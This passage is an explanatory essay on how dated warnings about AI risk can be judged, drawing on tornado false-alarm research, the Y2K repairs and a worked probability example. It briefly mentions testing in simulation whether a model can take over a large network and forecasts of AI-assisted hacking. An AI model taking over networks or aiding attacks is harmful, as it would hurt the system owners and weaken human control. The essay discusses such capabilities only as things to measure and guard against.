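A warning with a date gets more attention than one without, because a legislator can put off a danger that might arrive at any time. The six to 12 months in Amodei's warning end between March and September 2027, and the year in Hinton's ends that autumn. Governments are working to later dates. The G20 summit at which Burnham hopes to agree a compact on AI is on 27 and 28 November 2027, after both periods have ended. If Congress passed the SAFE bill on the first day of its new session, most of it would take effect in July 2028.

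If those dates pass without the predicted events, critics will say the warnings were false, and people may pay less attention to the next one. Weather forecasting provides some evidence for this effect. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. A typical increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

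A predicted disaster can also fail to happen because people took the warning seriously. In the 1990s many computers stored years as two digits, so 2000 would look like 1900. Engineers warned of failures in banks, power stations and aircraft, and governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many people concluded that the "Y2K" problem had been a hoax, while the engineers said the repairs had worked.

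Countries such as Italy and South Korea had prepared much less than the United States and had few serious problems, which led the economist John Quiggin and others to argue that much of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries may have relied less on old software, and they could use repairs that others had paid for. In Sheffield, one such software fault made a hospital computer miscalculate the ages of pregnant women and give more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. It seems reasonable to conclude that the danger was real and that some of the money was wasted, though nobody knows exactly how much.

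The better people prepare for a danger, the less a year without disaster shows about whether the danger is real. Suppose a legislator thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary. If it is real, the chance of disaster within a year is 80% when nobody prepares and 10% when people do. After a year without disaster, she should lower her estimate that the danger was real from 50% to about 17% if nobody prepared, but only to about 47% if people did.

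This reasoning can also protect someone whose warning was wrong, because they can always say that the precautions worked. The Y2K engineers had a better defence, because they could show the faulty code they had repaired. AI researchers can offer similar evidence if a warning describes an ability that they can test for. Amodei's warning was about what AI might become able to do, so the AI Security Institute could check in a simulation whether a model can take over a large network. If a model passes that test and its developer withholds it from the public, the result will be a record of the danger that was averted. If no model can do it by September 2027, Amodei will have been wrong about the date, regardless of how many precautions companies took.

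Warnings about events can also be checked. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September, told the BBC he expected a "large, large number of hacking incidents" in 2027. Britain's cyber security agency already counts reports of AI-assisted attacks, and Burnham said it had received more in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. But Coxon gave no number, so after 2027 people could still argue about what he meant by "large".
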